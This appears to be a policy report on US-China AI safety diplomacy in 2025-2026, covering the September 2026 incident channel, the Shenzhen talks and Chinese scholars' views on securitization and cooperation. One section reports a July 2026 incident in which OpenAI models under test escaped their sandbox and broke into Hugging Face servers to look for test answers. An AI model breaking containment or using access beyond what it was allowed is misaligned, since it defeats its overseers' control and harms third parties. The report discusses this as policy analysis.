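China presented its own version, called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in English, at an event connected with the Paris summit in February 2025. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development first and means roughly "China AI development and *anquan* research network".

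The Chinese name is more accurate, because the founders joined existing institutions instead of building a new one. The participants included Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI, and a research academy under the industry ministry. Leading figures included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award; and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who has long advised the government on AI policy.

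CnAISDA is a good place to find people who understand AI risk, and some of its members can test models themselves. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework in 2025 for managing the risks of frontier models, then used it to evaluate Chinese and foreign models. But CnAISDA is a network of research institutes. It has no legal power to make DeepSeek or Alibaba hand over an unreleased model, and it cannot make promises for the state. The internet regulator, which already requires companies to register public chatbots, is much closer to having the power to demand unreleased models.

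The American institute is an awkward partner too. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to assess foreign AI systems, including for backdoors. That September it published an evaluation critical of DeepSeek's models. CnAISDA's scientists would be comparing testing methods with an office that tests Chinese products as possible threats. The two could still share methods for testing, for example, whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, since such tests work the same way whoever made the model.

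### From Beijing in May to New York in September 2026

Official talks became possible again when Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and the two presidents agreed to start a dialogue on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit described the overall relationship in terms of "strategic stability", a phrase from nuclear deterrence that Chinese officials have used constantly since. An analysis published by Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

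In July Xi gave a speech warning that people could lose control of AI. The 2023 initiative had already called for human control, but the warning carried more weight coming from Xi. Officials soon used it for quite different purposes. Xi repeated it to Trump in September and November, while MOFCOM used it in October to justify its draft export catalogue.

China also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026. On July 17, at that year's World AI Conference, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly developing ones, according to Asia Times (2026). Trump and Xi had agreed on the AI dialogue two months before the conference, but Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted to talk because the partnerships had made it fear losing the race. The same commentators apparently did not expect the talks to ease American restrictions. They expected more restrictions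 and thought these would only speed up Chinese self-reliance.

In early September Reuters reported that the two governments were preparing talks on AI safety for mid-month, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应* (2026) ("Will China and the US soon hold AI talks? The foreign ministry responds"), which relayed the report in Chinese, said these would be the first formal talks devoted to AI in Trump's second term. Xinhua reported that when Mao Ning was asked about the talks on September 7, she said only that the two sides were communicating about AI.

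On September 20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world," as quoted in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). By the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

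MOFCOM described the meeting as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It needed the qualification because the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva. The qualification also reflects a change in who took part. Diplomats and security officials had met in Geneva, whereas in New York the leaders of the trade talks added AI to an agenda that already included tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the consultation as a whole, rather than the AI talks specifically, as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

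This arrangement has advantages because He Lifeng and Bessent deal directly with their presidents and meet often, whereas the Geneva delegates went home without a date for another meeting. But neither man specializes in testing AI models, and each wants many other things from his counterpart.

### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that, at the White House, he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. On September 25, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but the White House published one in its September fact sheet a few hours later.

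China's State Council confirmed it the next day in its own English text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages, which are nearly identical except for a few words:

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | They agree on its "establishment" |
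| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The term does not appear in this passage of the Chinese text. Either Beijing accepted the name only for American documents, or the White House overstated what Beijing had agreed to.

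The difference probably has little practical effect for now, since the White House applies "superintelligence" to all AI. But most researchers use the word for AI far more capable than any human, and a future American official who wanted to keep an embarrassing incident private could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent. The Chinese wording would not allow that argument. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses the even looser phrase "AI-related incidents", which might include a cyberattack in which AI was only one of the tools.

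Both texts call the November meeting the "next" exchange, so both governments count the talks in New York as the first. Both also refer to "risks", which avoids the ambiguity of *anquan*.

A larger disagreement soon appeared outside the text, over whether the dialogue should be tied to global governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. On September 28 Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to continue the dialogue, and in the same answer stressed the UN's central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. Beijing therefore hopes to connect the dialogue to global rules, while Washington accepts it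 only if it stays separate from them. The two can share warnings about accidents without settling this, but they would have trouble agreeing on common standards for releasing a model.

### Shenzhen and the November round

The follow-up was slow. On October 3, a week after the announcement, Axios still reported in a headline that the United States was planning "to propose" the notification system (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Wallstreetcn reported that Mao Ning suggested asking the "competent department" but did not name it.

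Bessent gave a fuller description on November 10, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the governments would discuss how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them. They also planned to exchange their best methods for evaluation and testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). This exchange is the most technical part of the plan, and CnAISDA's members would be most useful there.

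Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi had called for more cooperation on AI in the days before, Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*. At the talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again asked for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They had taken the same positions in September. In EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi asks for "safety coordination" in the headline and for action on "security risks" just below it, probably because an editor translated *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, differently each time.

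Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered "major" military operations. The narrower version would let a person start an operation and leave AI to choose the targets.

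These details come from the American account. According to a Caixin headline from the day of the meeting, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always stays under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but much less specific. It is also close to what Jiang Bin, the defense ministry spokesperson, had demanded of the Americans in March, so Beijing could agree to it without changing its position.

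It is unclear whether the separate AI round planned for November took place. On November 24, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next"), still described the next dialogue as set for that month, although the presidents had already met in Shenzhen. The round could have taken place without publicity. The two countries' new Board of Trade first met on November 13, by video, but MOFCOM did not announce the meeting until November 19, as Ng reported.

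### What the incident channel does not define

Some Americans compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That link, actually a teleprinter, began with a memorandum signed in 1963 that specified the equipment and cable routes. Each country's text of the September 2026 agreement has one sentence about the AI channel.

The sentence does not define "incident". Bessent's September proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security, and in November he spoke of serious incidents involving each country's models. It is unclear how these descriptions apply to open-weight models. If criminals in Brazil used DeepSeek's published weights on rented American servers to attack a hospital, the model would be Chinese, but an American company would be better able to see what it had done. Neither text specifies which government should warn the other, or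 whether this would be an AI incident or an ordinary crime.

It also does not specify who runs the channel. Bessent negotiated it, but the Treasury does not usually handle military or cyber emergencies. On the Chinese side, the candidates include MOFCOM, the foreign ministry, the internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security. Mao Ning's answer in October suggests that the foreign ministry was not in charge of the dialogue. The choice matters because a security ministry would be tempted to treat an American warning as intelligence about American weaknesses.

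Finally, there is no deadline for giving notice or answering it. Bessent promised "prompt" notices but gave no starting date or procedure. Older channels have been unreliable. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the defense ministers. An AI program that spreads through computer networks by itself could do its damage before officials decide whether to accept a call.

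Both governments also have reasons to stay silent. A rival that receives a warning learns that something has gone wrong in a leading laboratory, and possibly what it was working on. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before the first crisis. The officials who would use the channel have had very little practice. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) found experts who thought cybersecurity and crisis management were realistic places to start, because both countries are vulnerable there. Abiri considers notification a good first step but points out that it helps only after something has gone wrong, and wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

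### Talks and restrictions in the same weeks

Nearly every contact on AI came close to an American measure that Beijing resented:

| Chinese initiative or bilateral contact | American measure |
|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 18, 2023 | Second chip rule, the day before |
| Geneva talks, May 14, 2024 | Higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, chips and other goods, the same day |
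| Lima statement, November 16, 2024 | Third chip rule, 16 days later |
| Beijing summit, May 13 to 15, 2026 | White House memo on "industrial-scale" AI theft, in April |
| State visit to Washington, September 23 to 25, 2026 | Sanctions over the Google trade-secrets case, in October |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 19, 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips, three days earlier |

AI was only one source of friction around the May summit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists other American measures from those weeks, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces.

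Neither government publicly made the AI talks conditional on the other's trade or technology policy. The United States did more to keep the two subjects separate. It refused to negotiate over its technology restrictions in Geneva, and in September 2026 it kept chip export controls out of the discussion of the alert system, as Stanciuc reported. A Chinese negotiator could fairly complain that the United States wanted China's help with the dangers of AI while still restricting Chinese access to the technology.

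Beijing complained but kept attending the talks. On November 16, 2026, a reporter asked Mao Ning whether a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the presidents' meeting. According to China News Service, Mao criticized "closed and exclusive" circles but did not use the question to threaten a delay. She then said that the two sides were still in communication about the meeting.

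China suspended climate and military talks with the United States in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. It has never publicly suspended AI talks over the chip controls. The comparison is imperfect because Taiwan matters more to Beijing than chips do, but it suggests that Chinese leaders saw some benefit in the AI talks despite the controls. That benefit may have been prestige as much as safety, since a dialogue between "No. 1 and No. 2" also confirms China's rank.

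The new dialogue is still tied to trade, though more loosely, because it grew out of the trade consultations. The officials who discuss AI incidents also negotiate over tariffs, rare earths and chips, and either side could quietly slow talks on one subject to gain concessions on another. The trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. Ng reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue would have to move to another channel or lapse as the Geneva talks did.

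## Chinese arguments about security framing and safety cooperation, 2025 to 2026

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Party journal *Qiushi* published an essay under the pen name Qing Yuan that gave reasons both for holding AI talks and for expecting little from them. Qing Yuan warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and accused "individual countries" of eroding the trust that governments would need to address the problem. Several prominent Chinese specialists accept both claims but disagree about how much cooperation is still possible, and on which subjects.

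### Qing Yuan's warning and complaint

Qing Yuan warns, bluntly for a Party journal, that AI could develop goals people did not expect during an "intelligence explosion", when it rapidly improves itself, and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also lists dangers that have already arrived, including forged recordings of politicians and automated attacks on city water and power systems in 2026, and argues that no country can handle any of these dangers alone because they all cross borders.

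Qing Yuan later gives four reasons why international governance of AI works badly. Negotiations take years while the technology changes in months. Too many organizations write rules without coordinating. Governments agree on principles but interpret them differently, so one country may not accept another's audit of an algorithm. The last is the complaint that some countries, which Qing Yuan does not name, overstretch national security, issue repeated rounds of export controls and form clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan says their conduct has lowered trust between the major powers and stalled work on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment.

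The warning makes the complaint more serious. If the danger from AI crosses borders, American restrictions make everyone less safe, in addition to depriving China of some chips and sales, and Washington is to blame for more than unfair trade. The argument also lets a Party journal discuss human extinction without suggesting that China should slow down. But if AI might threaten human survival, a government also has a fair reason to limit who can build it, and Qing Yuan does not consider whether that reason could justify the chip controls.

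The complaint about clubs has some support. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 article by a participant in unofficial U.S.-China talks, recalls that the United States did not invite China to the 2024 San Francisco meeting of the network of AI safety institutes. By then, some Americans had their own complaint that the Chinese delegation in Geneva had too many diplomats and never seriously discussed the risks of frontier models. So export controls were not the only reason joint risk assessment stalled.

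Since full agreement is unlikely soon, Qing Yuan proposes starting with low-sensitivity subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday public services. Small projects with visible results would build trust for harder ones. But none of these subjects involves the models that worry Qing Yuan, so two governments could share flood forecasts for years without learning how to tell whether a model is evading human oversight.

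Such projects are also vulnerable to politics. China has already suspended climate talks once, over Taiwan, and the Trump administration is an unlikely partner for climate work because it has withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's (2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), which describes a break-in that month at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could exploit software flaws. It relaxed their safety limits to measure their full ability but gave them no direct access to the internet. The models used a flaw to get out of the isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers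 to look for it. Zhong Yan compares them to a student who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

Zhong Yan does not think the models meant any harm. They had one goal and enough tools to pursue it, but could not distinguish which obstacles they should leave alone. Zhong Yan blames American policy for the wider danger, saying that the United States leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety, and cites the break-in as a result. Zhong Yan also says that the European Union's strict rules hold back innovation, implying that China has the balance right.

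A rule requiring stronger isolation might have prevented the break-in, so weak regulation could be part of the explanation. But OpenAI was measuring how dangerous its models were, as a safety regulator would want, and the failure was in how it contained the test. Chinese regulation has not made Chinese models safe either. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. CAICT rated two high risk and nine medium risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

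Both *Qiushi* pieces contain an identical sentence that calls for opposing the overstretching of national security and the practice of putting one's own security above that of others. The editors probably took it from an official text. The pieces otherwise differ in tone. Zhong Yan named the United States in the website piece, but Qing Yuan, writing for the printed journal on the eve of a summit, mentioned neither the country nor the break-in.

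### What Lu and Cai would keep

When official talks looked unlikely, two scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai considered what room the rivalry left for cooperation. One of them, Lu Chuanying, had earlier written with Zhang Luyao about technology companies as a military asset. Lu and Cai (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("A new stage of the China-US AI contest under Trump 2.0"), argue that Washington once aimed to stay ahead but set out to make its lead permanent after DeepSeek and Alibaba came close, because a small lead no longer felt safe. Biden's officials had described their policy of strict controls on a few technologies as a "small yard, high fence", and Lu and Cai call Trump's version a big yard with a deep wall.

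Chinese writers notice the inconsistencies in American policy. Trump's officials attacked regulation in speeches but kept some risk management rules for the government's own use of AI. Their policy also contains conflicting parts, because markets need openness while economic nationalism requires protection.

Lu and Cai are less reliable on details. They attribute a February 2024 buy-American rule to the Trump administration, but Biden was president then. They also say that the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for model weights in March 2025, and seem to be confusing this with Biden's diffusion rule from that January. They interpret both the ban on H20 sales and the later decision to allow them as containment. The sales could have taken customers from Huawei, as they say, but a theory that fits both decisions is hard to test.

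Lu and Cai advise China and the United States to treat each field differently. The two countries should manage their competition in basic research, study risks together, complement each other in civilian uses and concentrate on crisis management in military matters. Lu and Cai want red lines for deepfakes, autonomous weapons and AI-driven attacks, compatible methods for testing models, and a crisis line. They also suggest joint research on generative AI as a bridge, which is hard to imagine while each government worries about what the other might learn from it.

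They expected little from governments under Trump and more from universities and companies, noting that Harvard, Tsinghua and Microsoft Research had continued academic cooperation through Trump's first term. They thought a growing number of accidents might eventually make official cooperation possible again.

Something like that happened within months. Geopolitechs argues that the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview was a very important reason for Washington's renewed interest in talks, because if Chinese companies could build something similar within a year, American controls on such models would achieve little unless China had controls too. This is one participant's interpretation, but the timing fits, since Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in May.

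If this account is right, Lu and Cai miss the distinction between treating AI as a danger, which gave the two governments something to discuss, and treating China as one, which made the discussion harder. They see the security framing mainly as an obstacle to cooperation, but in this case American officials wanted to talk to China because they had begun to see the technology itself as a security threat.

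### Qi Haotian's four kinds of relations

Qi Haotian (2025), who teaches at Peking University, tries to explain in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism") why the same two countries cooperate on some AI subjects and race on others. Qi sorts subjects by the level of their risks, meaning how much harm they could do, and by the identifiability of those risks, meaning how likely people are to recognize them, for instance through testing. Qi leaves probability out of the level because it would overlap with identifiability.

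| | Easy to identify | Hard to identify |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | Joint prevention, even between rivals | Race and confrontation |
| **Low risk** | Joint development | Cautious separation |

German and Chinese companies work together on automated factories, where faults are fairly easy to find and do limited damage. Qi also rates AI's demand for electricity as a low risk, but its long-term effects are hard to foresee, so each country deals with it alone.

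A machine that could launch nuclear missiles by itself could cause enormous harm, and everyone can identify that danger in advance. The grid therefore predicts that even rivals will cooperate to prevent it, as Biden and Xi did with their 2024 Lima statement.

If AI only sorts radar signals and advises the commander, a mistake could be just as deadly, but it might come from bad data or from an officer who trusts the machine too much. A foreign government could not see either problem. The subject therefore falls under race and confrontation, and the Lima statement indeed sets no limits on such advice. If engineers found a reliable way to detect these errors, the subject would move to joint prevention and become easier to negotiate.

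Qi makes much the same distinction in an essay for *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Qi writes that the hardest problem is that AI is embedded at many points in nuclear systems, so control involves much more than the launch button.

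This also shows a weakness in the grid, because nuclear command could go in either column depending on how one describes it. An analyst who already knows that two governments reached an agreement can always decide that the risk was easy to identify. Qi chose cases to illustrate each type, which shows that the types exist but not that the grid can be used to predict anything.

Still, the grid helps answer whether cooperation can survive securitization. Qi says that governments judge the level of a risk partly through their politics and culture. When Washington securitizes Chinese AI, it raises its own estimate of the risk. The grid then predicts a more defensive kind of cooperation on dangers that are easy to identify and a race on those that are hard to identify. Securitization should therefore do the most damage where nobody can yet measure the danger, as with loss of control over frontier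 models. Su and Jia's "common ignorance" is a similar idea. On this reasoning, the two countries would do better to start with methods for testing models than with flood warnings.

### Xiao Qian's agenda for the dialogue

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, put testing on the agenda three weeks before the official talks in New York. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, an article for the American magazine *Foreign Policy* that CISS reposted with a Chinese translation in September, divides the work into three areas:

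- **Misuse by criminals and terrorists.** The governments could agree on kinds of infrastructure that nobody should attack with AI, draw up a voluntary list of unacceptable cyber activities, and make their labels for AI-generated content compatible.
- **Malfunctions.** A technical working group could meet regularly to compare methods for testing models before release and for reporting incidents.
- **Effects on society.** Both countries worry about children, jobs and education.

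Xiao thinks that misuse offers the best chance of early results and that AI's effects on society are the least politically sensitive subject. Qing Yuan also wanted to begin with easy subjects, but Xiao's subjects at least concern harm done by AI.

A list of unacceptable cyber activities would be difficult to enforce, because both governments hack for intelligence and neither would let the other verify its compliance. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not steal commercial secrets by hacking, and American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. Comparing test methods requires less trust, because a laboratory can explain how it tests whether a model helps with a cyberattack without revealing what its best model can do.

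Xiao also draws a friendlier lesson from the Hugging Face break-in than Zhong Yan did. An open-source Chinese model from Zhipu reportedly helped contain the OpenAI agent. Xiao takes this as a sign that countries need each other when AI fails. The example is modest because anyone can use an open-source model without the Chinese government's help.

For emergencies, Xiao would first name contact points in the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis system later. Officials have the authority to act, but most of the knowledge is in companies and universities, so each government also needs better ways to reach its own experts. The incident channel the two countries announced in September fits this plan, though they have not publicly named any contacts.

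Xiao wants scientists to have online meetings or venues in third countries where they can disagree openly without fearing that it will make later travel or academic work harder. Chinese restrictions are part of this problem too, since leading AI researchers have reportedly been advised to avoid the United States.

Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Washington imposed new measures before the Shenzhen summit, and Trump and Xi discussed AI anyway. Holding off may matter more for a technical working group than for leaders, because the group's members would have less political protection.

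Unusually, Xiao criticizes both governments. Xiao faults Washington for saying it wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat, and Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which left Americans to shape it. Xiao also mentions that Alibaba banned Claude internally after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model. China was thus restricting an American AI product on security grounds, as Washington does with DeepSeek.

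American specialists made similar suggestions in October at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited and partly public information about incidents. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges on topics such as models that behave differently when they detect a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, did not think arms control was a suitable template at this stage, partly because the two countries see the risks differently.

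### What the Tsinghua and Brookings talks produced

CISS and Brookings have held unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019. Xiao and colleagues count 14 rounds, which led to research reports from each side and three reports on AI terminology. Shared definitions help negotiators who have to translate words like *anquan*. The talks continued under three American administrations and through the long gap in official dialogue after Geneva.

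The effects of the unofficial dialogues are harder to identify. Qi writes that they have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example. The 2026 report draws on the talks but has only Chinese authors, so it does not show which of its ideas the Americans accepted.

Qi wants a crisis channel used only to establish whether a dangerous AI anomaly is real, faked, local or spreading. Each side would fill in a short template with the time, the sector affected, its confidence about who was responsible and the steps it had taken, and would leave questions of blame for later. The template would settle what a warning should contain, which is one of the questions the official agreement leaves open.

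Sun Chenghao, another CISS researcher, proposes asking Britain, France and Russia to accept human control of nuclear weapons, and then extending the principle to other strategic weapons. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Dong Ting, also at CISS, worries about fake videos that enrage the public before anyone can check them, and suggests that in a crisis the two governments take a few hours to consult before responding. During the Cuban missile crisis, an important message from Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. Dong argues that the hotline set up afterwards was valuable because it gave leaders time.

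Xiao's own essay in the report warns that excessive securitization can make safety cooperation politically difficult just when countries need it most. In it, Xiao asks Washington to change its mindset but asks nothing similar of Beijing. The criticism that Beijing lacks an agenda came two months later, in the *Foreign Policy* article.

### Safety talk as a way to hold China back

Other Chinese writers think American warnings about AI are mainly a tool against China. Their best evidence is an essay that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on September 12, 2026, in which he asked the AI industry to slow down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman later endorsed it. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data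 centers outside China.

A *Global Times* editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). A longer *Global Times* article, which People's Daily Online reprinted in English as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), attributed the proposals to business motives. One expert consulted for the article, Liu Shaoshan of a robotics institute in Shenzhen, suspected Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese open-source competitors, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026). Another, the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang, called the proposals biased and contradictory.

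The suspicion is reasonable up to a point. A plan that slows everyone down but denies only one country the best chips would preserve the American lead, and BIS did restrict remote access two months later. But the critics treat preserving that lead as a hidden motive, when Amodei had stated it openly. Someone can sincerely fear AI and also want the United States to stay ahead, and Amodei's essay expresses both views.

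Geopolitechs reports more careful doubts among Chinese participants and analysts. Some think America asks for guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. That pattern fits 2026 better than 2024, when Washington sought the Geneva talks even though its lead looked larger. Others doubt that an agreement would survive Congress or the next president, or worry that a deal between two powers would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries.

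The hardest doubt to answer is that joint tests of a frontier model could let American intelligence learn how a Chinese company built it, especially if inspectors could see the weights and training data. Without inspection, however, a promise would be hard to verify. Even if both governments were sincere, inspectors with enough access to detect a violation would also see commercial secrets. This is less of a problem for open-weight models, which American officials can already download and test without permission. An agreement could start with those models, but it would then leave out unreleased ones, for which early warning would be most useful.

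American critics similarly suspect that Beijing will use safety talks as cover for objecting to export controls, according to one contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* The contributor concedes that they may be right, and the Chinese delegation did raise American restrictions in Geneva.

Some of the distrust is directed at companies more than governments. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu fears a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else makes do with weak versions, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share theirs openly and cheaply. Liu expects AI to match Liu's own specialized programming skills within a year, but feels unable to stop developing it because other companies would continue. A treaty between Washington and Beijing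 that left the best models with a handful of approved companies would confirm Liu's fear.

Nobody seems to have counted how many Chinese scholars or officials hold these suspicions. The closest figures come from AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), which examined 61 mainland Chinese media sources on four Western essays, including *Situational Awareness* and an earlier one by Amodei. It found that 85 percent took no position on the essays' content, so at most about nine of the 61 could have been hostile.

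Editing partly explains that neutrality. Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. One financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's January 2026 essay but left out the paragraph that calls the Chinese Communist Party a threat, so its readers had less reason to be suspicious than readers of the original. The count also predates the September quarrel and covers mostly technology media. It shows that Chinese outlets did not automatically attack American safety writing, but it does not show what policy specialists thought of it.

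### Writers who fault Chinese policy

Chinese critics of Beijing's own AI policy mostly write about domestic law. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls China's AI rules fragmented and insufficient, with weak enforcement and unclear lines of authority. Zhou rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, and wants a comprehensive law and, for extreme cases, a State Council power to suspend development of a dangerous system. Zhou's criticism is awkward for the Chinese experts in the unofficial talks who asked why Washington should lead on safety when China already had a fuller set of rules.

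In its November 2025 report, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely soon. The report also found that Chinese safety tests concentrate on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values, while foreign tests pay more attention to frontier risks. A year later, Qing Yuan wrote in *Qiushi* that signs of models escaping human constraint were already visible. The Hugging Face break-in happened between the two publications and may have changed opinion, but one essay does not show that regulators have changed their priorities. An American negotiator could reasonably ask what China now requires its own companies to test.

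There is no count of these critics either, and a count of published criticism would depend as much on what editors allow as on what specialists believe. The critics also stay within limits. Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law, which makes it a fairly safe subject for debate. Xiao was able to complain that Beijing had no public agenda for the dialogue. But Zhou, Xiao and the other Chinese scholars who regret the loss of trust do not blame it on military-civil fusion or China's own export controls.

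## How far American measures explain Chinese self-reliance and competition

Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that every blockade leads to a breakthrough. American opponents of the chip controls make much the same argument, while supporters answer that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance anyway. Official statements cannot settle this, because Chinese ministries have reason to call the controls useless whether or not they work. Better evidence comes from state spending, company purchases, and how the state and companies responded when Washington relaxed some of its rules.

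### Three explanations and their predictions

American measures could have created China's drive for self-reliance, sped up an existing one, or given Beijing a justification for something it would have done anyway. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

| American measures... | Timing | Chinese companies | If Washington loosens controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| created the drive | Little serious effort before the restrictions | Buy foreign products until they lose access | Government and companies both return to American suppliers |
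| sped it up | Earlier effort, with a jump in results after the restrictions | Start choosing Chinese products they used to avoid, for fear of losing supply | Companies buy some American products but keep their Chinese suppliers |
| gave it a justification | Steady growth with no break | Switch mainly when officials order or pay them to | Beijing keeps American products out and finds another reason |

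It is hard to tell whether a government is alarmed by a foreign threat or is using it to justify orders it already wanted to give, because both can be true. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 chip rule, so any rise in Chinese attention to AI after that has at least two possible causes.

China's drive for self-reliance began years before the chip controls, so they can't have created it. The Big Fund and Xi's 2016 speech both came earlier, and the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) traces the official emphasis on "indigenous" innovation back to 2006. In October 2018 Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, that China must keep the key technologies of AI firmly in its own hands. That was six months after the ZTE ban but four years before the chip rule.

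### Funding and official language

The Big Fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014 and 204 billion in its second in 2019. Its third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, or $47.5 billion according to a Caixin report cited in *U.S. Export Control Policies on China's Semiconductor Industry*, a Taiwanese master's thesis (Chen, 2025). The third round is the only one since October 2022, and it was about as large as the first two combined.

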